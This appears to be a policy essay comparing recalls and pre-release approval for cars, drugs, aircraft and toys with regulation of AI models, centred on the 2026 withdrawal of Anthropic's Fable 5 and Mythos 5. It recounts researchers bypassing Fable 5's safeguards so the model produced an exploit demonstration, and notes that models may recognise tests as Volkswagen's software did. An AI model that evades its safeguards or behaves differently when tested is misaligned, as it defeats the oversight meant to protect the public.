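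NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion, though it has closed another such inquiry faster. In April 2026 it ended one that had begun in early 2025, into a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla by remote control. According to *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* (Goytia, 2026), the agency found only low-speed incidents and judged Tesla's software updates sufficient. Minor parking damage is easier to deal with than driver inattention, which NHTSA can't measure directly.

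### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so it can update every one itself. In 2026 it still had to recall them twice for much the same behaviour.

On 11 April a Waymo in the Phoenix area drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April, and on 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane, The Washington Times (2026) reported. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and the update began on 16 June, about nine weeks after the first incident.

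In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes and another for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the total at 4,488 vehicles, the entire fleet. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem and that it was still developing a remedy.

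The June update may have worked for the situations Waymo had seen by then but missed others that a person would consider similar. Incidents also continued after an earlier recall. Waymo told NHTSA in December 2025 that all the affected vehicles had new software to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. On 9 November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer, when few school buses run.

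A company that retrains driving software to fix a fault can't be as sure of the repair as a mechanic who replaces a cracked part. It knows only that the new version passes the tests it has, so a recall should probably include tests that someone else designed. California's order kept the robotaxis off the roads where the fault was dangerous but let them keep running on city streets, which is a sensible way to limit harm until a repair is finished.

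### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government's first withdrawal of a frontier model took one evening. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified weaknesses in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about this. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order on voluntary testing, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department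 barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government did not publish the order or its reasons. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", used only after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions claims that there were other reasons, namely that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, and that the order was part of the company's older quarrel with the Pentagon.

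Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, the weaknesses were minor and already known, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including several older and weaker ones, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says all eight could produce the same demonstration.

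This evidence comes from the company with the most to lose, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Officials could still reasonably have feared that a small flaw in the safeguards would lead to a larger one, since the model was exceptionally good at hacking. That fear is a better reason for a few days of urgent testing than for singling out one company, when rivals' models could do what the report described.

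On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to report serious misuse.

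Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later, the White House said in a statement about GPT-5.6 that companies need no permission, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's use of "approve".

### Is using a chatbot an export?

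The Anthropic order was probably based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters to stop particular Chinese customers from buying chips. Just Security calls the breadth of the order unprecedented, because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

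Lawyers disagree about whether anything was exported. The models' weights stayed on computers that Anthropic controlled, and users only sent questions and received answers. But American law has long treated giving a foreigner controlled technical knowledge as a "deemed export", even inside the United States, and the department's letter of 26 June used that term. If a model's answers count as technical knowledge, the order has a basis. Reddie describes the question as unsettled.

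The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the order could not have worked as an export control. Nothing in it stopped an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

No court appears to have ruled on the order before the government lifted it. A challenge would have been difficult because the 2018 Act exempts these decisions from the law under which courts usually review agency actions. Anthropic would have had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

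### What a recall procedure would have added

| | Autopilot recall | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Published analysis of 956 crashes | A report by one company, which the government didn't publish |
| **Company's chance to respond** | Eight weeks of meetings | Hours, by a White House official's account |
| **Stated reason** | Public description of the defect | A letter without details, by Anthropic's account |
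| **Effect on users** | Cars stayed in use during the repair | Everyone lost access the same evening |
| **Check of the repair** | Open inquiry into the remedy | Tests by CAISI before the models returned |

The Fable order is better than the Tesla case in the last row because the government tested the repair before the product went back to the public, whereas in the Tesla case testing followed the repair.

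NHTSA's pace would be far too slow for a model that was helping criminals break into hospitals. The Atlantic Council proposes an emergency procedure instead. The Commerce Department would publish the criteria for restricting a model, including how much notice the company gets and how it can appeal. Officials would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending public access. They would send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

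The written finding would have helped Anthropic most, because the company could then have answered specific claims. The 30-day limit wouldn't have helped, because the controls lasted only 18 days. Requiring *ongoing* harm is also very strict. If testers found a simple way to get a model to design a pathogen, officials shouldn't have to wait for someone to use it before acting. A finding of likely and severe harm would be a better test.

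Officials would also need a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring four things: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. The list is reasonable, but a developer whose models officials may restrict shouldn't do the scoring. The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI make the finding and that the export-control office act only on that basis. It also warns that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can trigger a ban.

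### Powers to withdraw AI in Europe and the United States

If a market surveillance authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the rules of the EU's AI Act, the Act already lets it order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. The authority must state its exact grounds and explain how to appeal. It normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond first, but it can skip this step in an emergency. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban or withdraw the system itself. If neither the Commission nor any other member state objects within three months, the rest of the EU must also restrict the system. An authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

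Toys and medical devices mostly go through similar procedures under their own product laws. For hiring software and other listed high-risk uses, the power to order correction or withdrawal will have little effect before December 2027, because few requirements apply to them until then.

For general-purpose models, the European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before it does, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers legally binding. The private deal between Anthropic and the Commerce Department was similar in substance, but the Commission would need a formal decision to bind a developer, and the developer could challenge that decision in court.

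No US federal law gives an agency a power designed for withdrawing AI models. The closest bill may be the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for releasing a system without doing so. But as introduced, the bill would let a developer that took part release its model even if it did badly, unless Congress passed further legislation. The emergency shutdown power that a California agency recommended in November would come closer to the European power.

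Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company would benefit from predictable rules, as would its competitors and customers.

### Downloadable models and hosted models

All these powers depend on the company still controlling its product. The AI Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from reaching new users, and recall as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The developer of a hosted model can do both by switching off a server. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may have copied them, and the developer can't reach the computers the copies run on and often doesn't know who has them. An authority can order the developer and large download sites to remove the files, which slows the spread to new users but doesn't affect existing copies.

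In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Someone posted them on a file-sharing network within about a week, and Meta's takedown requests didn't get the copies back. Correcting a model after its weights have spread is just as hard, because people who want the old behaviour will keep the old file even if the developer publishes a safer version.

Kimi K2.7, one of the eight models that reproduced the Fable 5 demonstration, belongs to a Chinese family of models with downloadable weights. The American order therefore took the demonstrated ability away from Anthropic's customers but left it available to anyone with enough computing power. For downloadable models, testing before release matters more than any recall power, because it may be impossible to withdraw them after release.

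Withdrawing a hosted model immediately cuts off everyone who depends on it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that several allied governments were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access, received an offer in early June and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The attackers these governments were defending against could keep using other tools. Froman expects some countries to turn to domestic models or to open ones, largely Chinese, which nobody can switch off but are less capable and carry their own risks.

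A regulator can reduce this harm by giving hospitals and security teams a few days' notice, exempting users whom the developer has already checked, or blocking only the dangerous function. Fable 5 now takes the last approach, with an older model answering the requests its filter blocks. Organizations that rely on a hosted model should also keep a tested alternative, as the FDA learned when it had to move Elsa off Claude.

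### Compensation under the EU's new directive

A recall fixes the product but doesn't compensate people the product has already hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for them to get compensation if the product goes on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive replaces a 1985 law and explicitly defines software, including AI, as a product. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt.

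Suppose a talking bear sold in Germany next year tells a child how to light a match, and the child is burned. The parents would have to prove that the bear was defective, that the child was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the toy maker was careless. They could also sue the supplier of the bear's AI model as the maker of a defective component. If the toy maker is outside the EU, they could sue the importer.

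The parents would find it hard to prove what went wrong inside the software. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, such as conversation records, and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules therefore also affects compensation, because claimants can't rely on a breach of rules that don't apply yet. A recall also counts as relevant evidence. If an update introduces the defect after sale, the maker remains liable as long as it controls the updates.

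The toy maker might reply that the bear only supplied information. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's highest court held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The parents could answer, with good reason, that their complaint is about software that lacked a working filter, whereas the newspaper was an ordinary one with a bad article in it. Courts will have to decide when harmful output counts as a defect in the software and when it is only information.

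The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software can't claim under it, nor can a business that loses its chatbot for 19 days. The Commission proposed a separate law to help people bring fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

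### Compensation in American courts

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and juries decide many of the cases. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida that killed a 22-year-old woman and injured her companion. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The driver was using Autopilot and looking for a phone he had dropped. He admitted his own fault, but the jury, like NHTSA, evidently thought Tesla should have expected such behaviour.

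Courts hearing chatbot cases first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot character, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it.

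The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's design was defective and that the company failed to warn users. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that he had misused the product and broken its terms. This resembles a carmaker's defence that a driver was inattentive, and both defences are weaker if the company could foresee the misuse, in this case that distressed teenagers would use ChatGPT this way. Causation is harder to prove than in a car crash because many things can contribute to a suicide.

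People harmed only by a chatbot's factual errors have had less success. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters, who ChatGPT had falsely said was accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that the chatbot could make mistakes.

The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products under federal law and let people injured by them sue the developers. Families would no longer have to establish that a chatbot is a product before a court could consider what it did, as Garcia had to in her son's case, but they would still have to prove that a defect in the chatbot caused the harm.

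## How the rules for drugs, cars, aircraft and toys compare

People hurt by a drug, car, aircraft or toy can sue for compensation, but because these products can kill, governments also have rules for testing them and for reporting what goes wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for similar rules for frontier models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that the best analogy was to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. Those three industries work under very different rules, though. A drug company usually spends years on trials before it can sell anything, while an American carmaker can put a new car on sale without any official approving its crash safety.

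### Before and after sale

In most of these industries the maker pays for the testing, and the main difference is who checks the results.

| Product | Who tests before sale | Who pays | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs (US) | The maker, in trials that the FDA reviews | The maker, including a fee for the review | The drug is safe and effective for a stated use |
| Cars (US) | The maker | The maker | The car meets federal safety standards, by the maker's own certification |
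| Cars (EU) | A designated technical service or the approval authority | The maker | A sample car meets EU rules |
| Aircraft (US) | The maker, under FAA supervision | The maker, while the public funds the FAA | The design is airworthy and the factory can reproduce it |
| Toys (US) | A laboratory that the CPSC accepts | The maker or importer | Samples meet the toy safety standard |
| Electrical goods (US) | Usually a private certifier | The maker | Usually nothing under federal law, though many shops expect a certificate |
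| Frontier models (US) | The developer, and CAISSI by agreement | The developer, while the public funds CAISSI | Nothing under federal law |

After sale, the differences are larger.

| Product | What companies must report | Who investigates | What an authority can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs (US) | Serious, unexpected reactions, within 15 days | FDA | Loss of approval, but rarely a recall |
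| Cars (US) | Safety defects within five working days, and claims and complaints every quarter | NHTSA, and separate accident investigators for some crashes | Recall |
| Cars (EU) | Serious risks, immediately | National authorities and the Commission | Recall, loss of approval, fines |
| Aircraft (US) | Accidents, serious incidents and certain failures | Separate accident investigators, and the FAA | Repairs, or grounding of a whole fleet |
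| Toys and electrical goods (US) | Possible substantial hazards, within 24 hours | CPSC | Recall, after a formal hearing |
| Frontier models (US) | Critical incidents, under some state laws | Nobody with that specific job | No power designed for the purpose |

### What a drug trial can miss

A drug company must send the FDA its plan for the first human trial and can begin 30 days later if the FDA doesn't object. The company starts with a few dozen volunteers, moves on to perhaps several hundred patients, and finally compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in trials that typically involve 300 to 3,000 people. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. A company that applies for approval pays a fee of about $4.7 million, and FDA staff normally aim to finish their review within ten months of accepting the application.

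Amodei estimates that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. Wouters, McKee and Luyten estimated in 2020 that a company spends a median of about $1 billion per approved drug, including the cost of failed drugs.

Trials of this size still miss rare harms. By the 3/*n* rule, a side effect that appears in none of 3,000 patients could affect one patient in 1,000. Some harms also take longer to show up than a trial lasts. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and millions of people had taken it by the time its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

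### Crash tests and a car that recognised its test

NHTSA checks American cars after they go on sale. It buys them from dealers so the maker can't supply a strengthened one. It tests some against the legal standards and crashes others for its star ratings. In one rating test, the car hits a solid barrier at 35 miles an hour. A bad rating doesn't stop anyone from selling the car, but buyers can see it.

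Published ratings can change designs without any legal force. In 2012 IIHS, the insurers' institute that studied Waymo, introduced a test in which only the driver's-side front corner of the car hits the barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars did well. Manufacturers redesigned their cars and scores rose quickly. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all done well on the driver's side, and only one earned the top rating. Some manufacturers had evidently improved the side they expected the institute to test. AI developers could easily do the same with a published set of test questions.

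In Europe, a maker can't sell a new type of car until a national authority has approved a sample. The approval is valid across the EU, and the maker then certifies that each car it builds matches the sample.

Official approval didn't catch the software that Volkswagen had put in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide, which recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. American officials missed this too, although the United States requires approval for a car's emissions. University researchers found the evidence by measuring exhaust gases on ordinary roads. Since 2020, EU countries have had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. The Commission can run its own tests and fine a maker up to €30,000 per car.

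Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, whereas a language model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. In both cases, testers need evidence from ordinary use, collected in ways the product can't easily detect.

### One failure in a billion flying hours

The FAA says a new type of airliner typically takes five to nine years to certify. In its guidance, it asks the maker to show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft will happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours. No test flight programme could show this directly, because by the 3/*n* rule it would take three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

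Engineers calculate the rate instead. If each of three independent systems fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. For this calculation, engineers need to know how often each part fails, and the failures must be independent. Nobody can yet calculate such a rate for a language model, because its behaviour doesn't come from separate parts with known failure rates. Adding two more models as checks wouldn't give the same assurance, because their mistakes wouldn't be independent.

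After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the cause. It is separate from the FAA, so it can find that the FAA contributed to the accident. It cannot make rules or impose fines, but it recommends changes, and the FAA has to respond within 90 days. Investigators accept technical help from the manufacturer and the airline but exclude those companies' lawyers. Nobody can use the board's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information.

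Aviation's confidential reporting system came out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

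The Aviation Safety Reporting System started in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA normally won't fine someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, say the system contributed to a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades. It probably did, but aircraft, navigation and training also improved in those years, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall came from the reports.

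### Toys, plugs and the CPSC

American toy testing became mandatory after companies recalled millions of toys in 2007, many of them for lead paint. Under a 2008 law, children's products must be tested against the rules that apply to them by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. The laboratory measures lead and other chemicals, looks for parts a child could choke on, and drops, twists and pulls the toy to see whether it breaks into dangerous pieces. The maker has to repeat the tests regularly, usually every year, and whenever it changes the toy in a way that could affect the results.

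Most household electrical goods have no such requirement. Makers instead pay private certifiers. The best known is UL, founded in 1894 as Underwriters Laboratories. UL tests a sample, lets the maker use the UL mark, and then inspects the factory without warning. Shops, insurers and local building codes often require a certificate, so a maker without one may struggle to sell its product.

This system can react quickly. Self-balancing scooters known as hoverboards began catching fire in 2015, and UL had a safety standard for their electrical systems within months. Amazon demanded proof of safety from sellers, and the CPSC told makers in February 2016 to meet the new standard. In July companies recalled about 500,000 boards. But the private certifiers had no standard until after the fires started, and the recall still needed the backing of a public authority.

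The CPSC has considerable legal powers but can be slow to use them. A company must tell the agency within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a dangerous defect, and can face a fine of about $17 million for a series of violations. To order a recall, however, the agency must first hold a formal hearing. It began a case against Amazon in July 2021 and took three years to decide that the company was legally responsible for more than 400,000 dangerous items from other sellers, including faulty carbon monoxide alarms. Amazon then went to court. The agency must also usually notify a company before publicly naming its product, which delays warnings.

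The CPSC has little capacity to use these powers. In 2025 it had a budget of about $150 million to cover thousands of types of products. President Trump removed three of its five commissioners that May, and by the end of August Feldman was the only one left.

Even a successful recall often leaves dangerous products in people's homes. CPSC staff reported in 2017 that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had. The share no longer in use was probably higher, because people throw cheap goods away without telling anyone. For cars, the US Government Accountability Office put the average completion rate at about 65% in 2011. Tesla's software recall reached nearly 99%. The developer of a hosted AI model can update it for every user at once, so repairs are easier to deliver than they are for household products.

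### A model has no fixed recipe or single purpose

A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it makes a major change to how it manufactures a drug, so patients next year will get essentially the same drug that was tested in the trial. An AI company, by contrast, can change a hosted model overnight. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July 2026 and launched GPT-6 Astra within months, so a ten-month review of GPT-5.6 would still have been under way when GPT-6 Astra launched.

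Better tools or more computing power per answer can also make a model more capable, which weakens rules based on the amount of training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training calculations in one design but might take only 10²⁴ in another that tries a problem many times before answering. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ calculations. The second model would fall below that threshold, so it would be classed as a systemic risk only if the Commission designated it on other grounds.

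The difference in purpose is smaller than it seems, because the FDA approves a drug for a stated use but American doctors can legally prescribe it for others, and often do. Toys are a better guide than drugs. A laboratory doesn't know whether a child will hug a teddy bear or throw it downstairs, so it tests for a list of serious hazards under rough but foreseeable treatment. Regulators could test a general-purpose AI model the same way. Amodei's June plan roughly does this by limiting mandatory testing to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

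A pass would then have a narrow meaning, for instance that testers couldn't get useful help with a listed weapon from a particular version of the model, with particular tools and a set amount of computing power. It would have to lapse when the developer significantly changed any of these. It wouldn't mean that the model gave good medical advice or was suitable for children.

### The case for approval before release

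Approval matters most for harms that nobody can reverse. A manufacturer can recall some of a bad batch of toasters after they reach the shops, but released copies of a model's weights stay in circulation. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that governments have often acted only after a disaster. The United States, for example, created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher argue that with AI, acting afterwards may be too late.

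AI developers also face less market pressure to make their products safe than most manufacturers do. The person hurt by a toaster is usually the buyer or someone in the same house. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the patients weren't the developer's customers and couldn't have chosen a safer model. The threat of lawsuits helps, but a court can't collect more than the company has, so a company that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little extra reason to avoid a worse one.

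Requiring approval also shifts the job of producing evidence from officials to the developer, which must provide enough to satisfy them and loses time if it holds documents back. Without that requirement, officials must show that a model is dangerous, usually with information that the developer controls.

Supporters disagree about whether the tester should have a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator couldn't block a release under a plan OpenAI published in June, whereas the government could under Anthropic's plan. A tester without a veto can still warn the public, but the company decides whether to launch, and it will be under the most commercial pressure when the results are bad.

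### The case against it

An approval system needs a test that officials can use to decide whether to approve a product. Crash testers know roughly how much force breaks a neck, but AI testers know much less about how a model's score on a hacking exercise relates to real-world damage. UK AISI warned in 2024 that the science was too young to certify a model as safe. If the test is unreliable, officials will approve some dangerous models and hold back some harmless ones. Official approval could also make customers less careful.

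Delay can do harm, as Amodei argues about medicine. In the essay that proposes approval for AI, he says the current drug rules will cause a backlog if AI produces many more good drugs, and he wants regulators to accept computer simulations in place of some slower tests. These positions are compatible because he expects the dangers of frontier models to grow quickly and new drugs to become safer and more predictable. But an AI regulator could easily end up with the same backlog.

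Mark and Scher support approval but warn that ordinary American rule-making may be too slow for AI. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law, and that developers would challenge it as a restriction on speech. Carmakers have no comparable argument against rules for brakes. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that an approval system with proper safeguards could survive a challenge.

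Political control is perhaps the hardest objection to answer, because an official who can block a model can also favour a friend or punish a critic. The removals at the CPSC show how quickly a president can change a safety agency's leadership, and a new AI regulator might be no better protected. But the government was able to pull two Anthropic models in June even without an approval law. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relays a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. An approval law with a right of appeal would make officials' power more formal but also easier to challenge.

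### Amodei's November plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and control over the general pace of development. In VandeHei and Allen's summary (*Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026), a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training as well as releases. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

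Unlike anything in ordinary product law, the waiting period restricts what a company does with its own model in its own offices. The nearest equivalent is the 30 days that a drug company waits before its first human trial. The waiting period could also slow progress much more than a delay to public release would. If every release came two months late, customers would always be two months behind, but the developer could carry on at full speed. If a developer builds a new model every four months and can do nothing useful while it waits, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months. The developer would then build three or four models in two years instead of six. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model.

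David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation to benefit itself. He wrote that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and doesn't suit the many small models that businesses customise for their own use.

An audit with a fixed price would burden small developers more than large ones. If it cost $5 million, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.025% of that revenue on it, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, also argues that Anthropic has a motive to want regulation, because it can't afford to lose its place in what is effectively an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

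A motive doesn't make the proposal wrong, though, and product law can protect small firms. American toy makers with little more than $1 million in revenue can skip some outside tests on products they make in small numbers, but not the tests for lead paint or small parts. Amodei's June plan would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would leave out most of the small custom models that worry Sacks. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers should be able to change what the threshold measures, as well as its level, when it stops identifying the right companies. Exempting models based on size alone would be risky, however. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

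Sacks would rather rely on product liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies they were free to slow down on their own and should stop asking for an approval process that would override liability. He is right that approval shouldn't protect a company from being sued, but a country can have both approval and liability, as the EU and the United States do for many products. Liability alone does little about harms too large for the company to pay for. Anthropic's June proposal included fines that would rise with repeated violations and depend on worldwide revenue (Quartz, 2026), which makes it less likely that the company only wants to burden its smaller rivals.

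The details of any bill will be a better test of capture. They include who writes the standards, whether existing models are exempt, and whether a new company can get an evaluator as quickly as Anthropic can. Congress may soon have to settle them. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that their leaders have called for an AI bill, though the White House may not welcome one.

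### What AI regulators could copy

Comparing different technologies can be useful even when a policy can't be transferred from one to the other. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Hatz counts it as a lesson when a successful nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI.

Anonymous testing of products already on sale is the easiest practice to apply to AI. A public authority could open ordinary accounts with every major chatbot, run the same tests on each, and publish the results. It would not need new powers to approve products, and the tests would cost little compared with crashing cars. The authority should change the questions often and keep some secret to avoid the mistake made in the early corner-crash tests.

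The toy rule on changes would also work well for AI products, with new tools and larger computing budgets counting as changes. Small updates happen constantly, so the regulator would need to specify which of those also count.

Congress could set up a separate body to investigate AI accidents, modeled on the NTSB. It would need the power to demand records, and developers would have to keep records useful to an investigation. Gupta and colleagues suggest something like an aircraft's black box for AI in finance, which would preserve the system's decision logic, unusual inputs and any human intervention. For an AI agent, the record would include its instructions, its actions and the exact model version.

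Confidential reporting to a neutral body could protect engineers as it protects pilots, without protecting the developer. Some AI systems have only a few people working on them, though, so removing the name from a report might not hide who wrote it.

Approval would need more changes. The drug-trial rule is a good starting point, because the company can go ahead after 30 days unless the regulator objects. For a frontier model, the regulator could face a similar deadline and have to give reasons for any objection. It could extend the review only if the developer had withheld something or the tests had found a specific danger. This would limit delay, but a regulator with as few staff as CAISI might let models through because it ran out of time.

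Private certification could suit AI toys, hiring software and other products with a fairly clear purpose. Shops and business customers could insist on a certificate, as they do for electrical goods. Private certification is poorly suited to catastrophic risks, because the people a catastrophe would hurt have no say in which certificate the buyer accepts.

The aircraft maker's calculated failure rate doesn't fit AI at all, and neither does an approval that lasts as long as a pill's.
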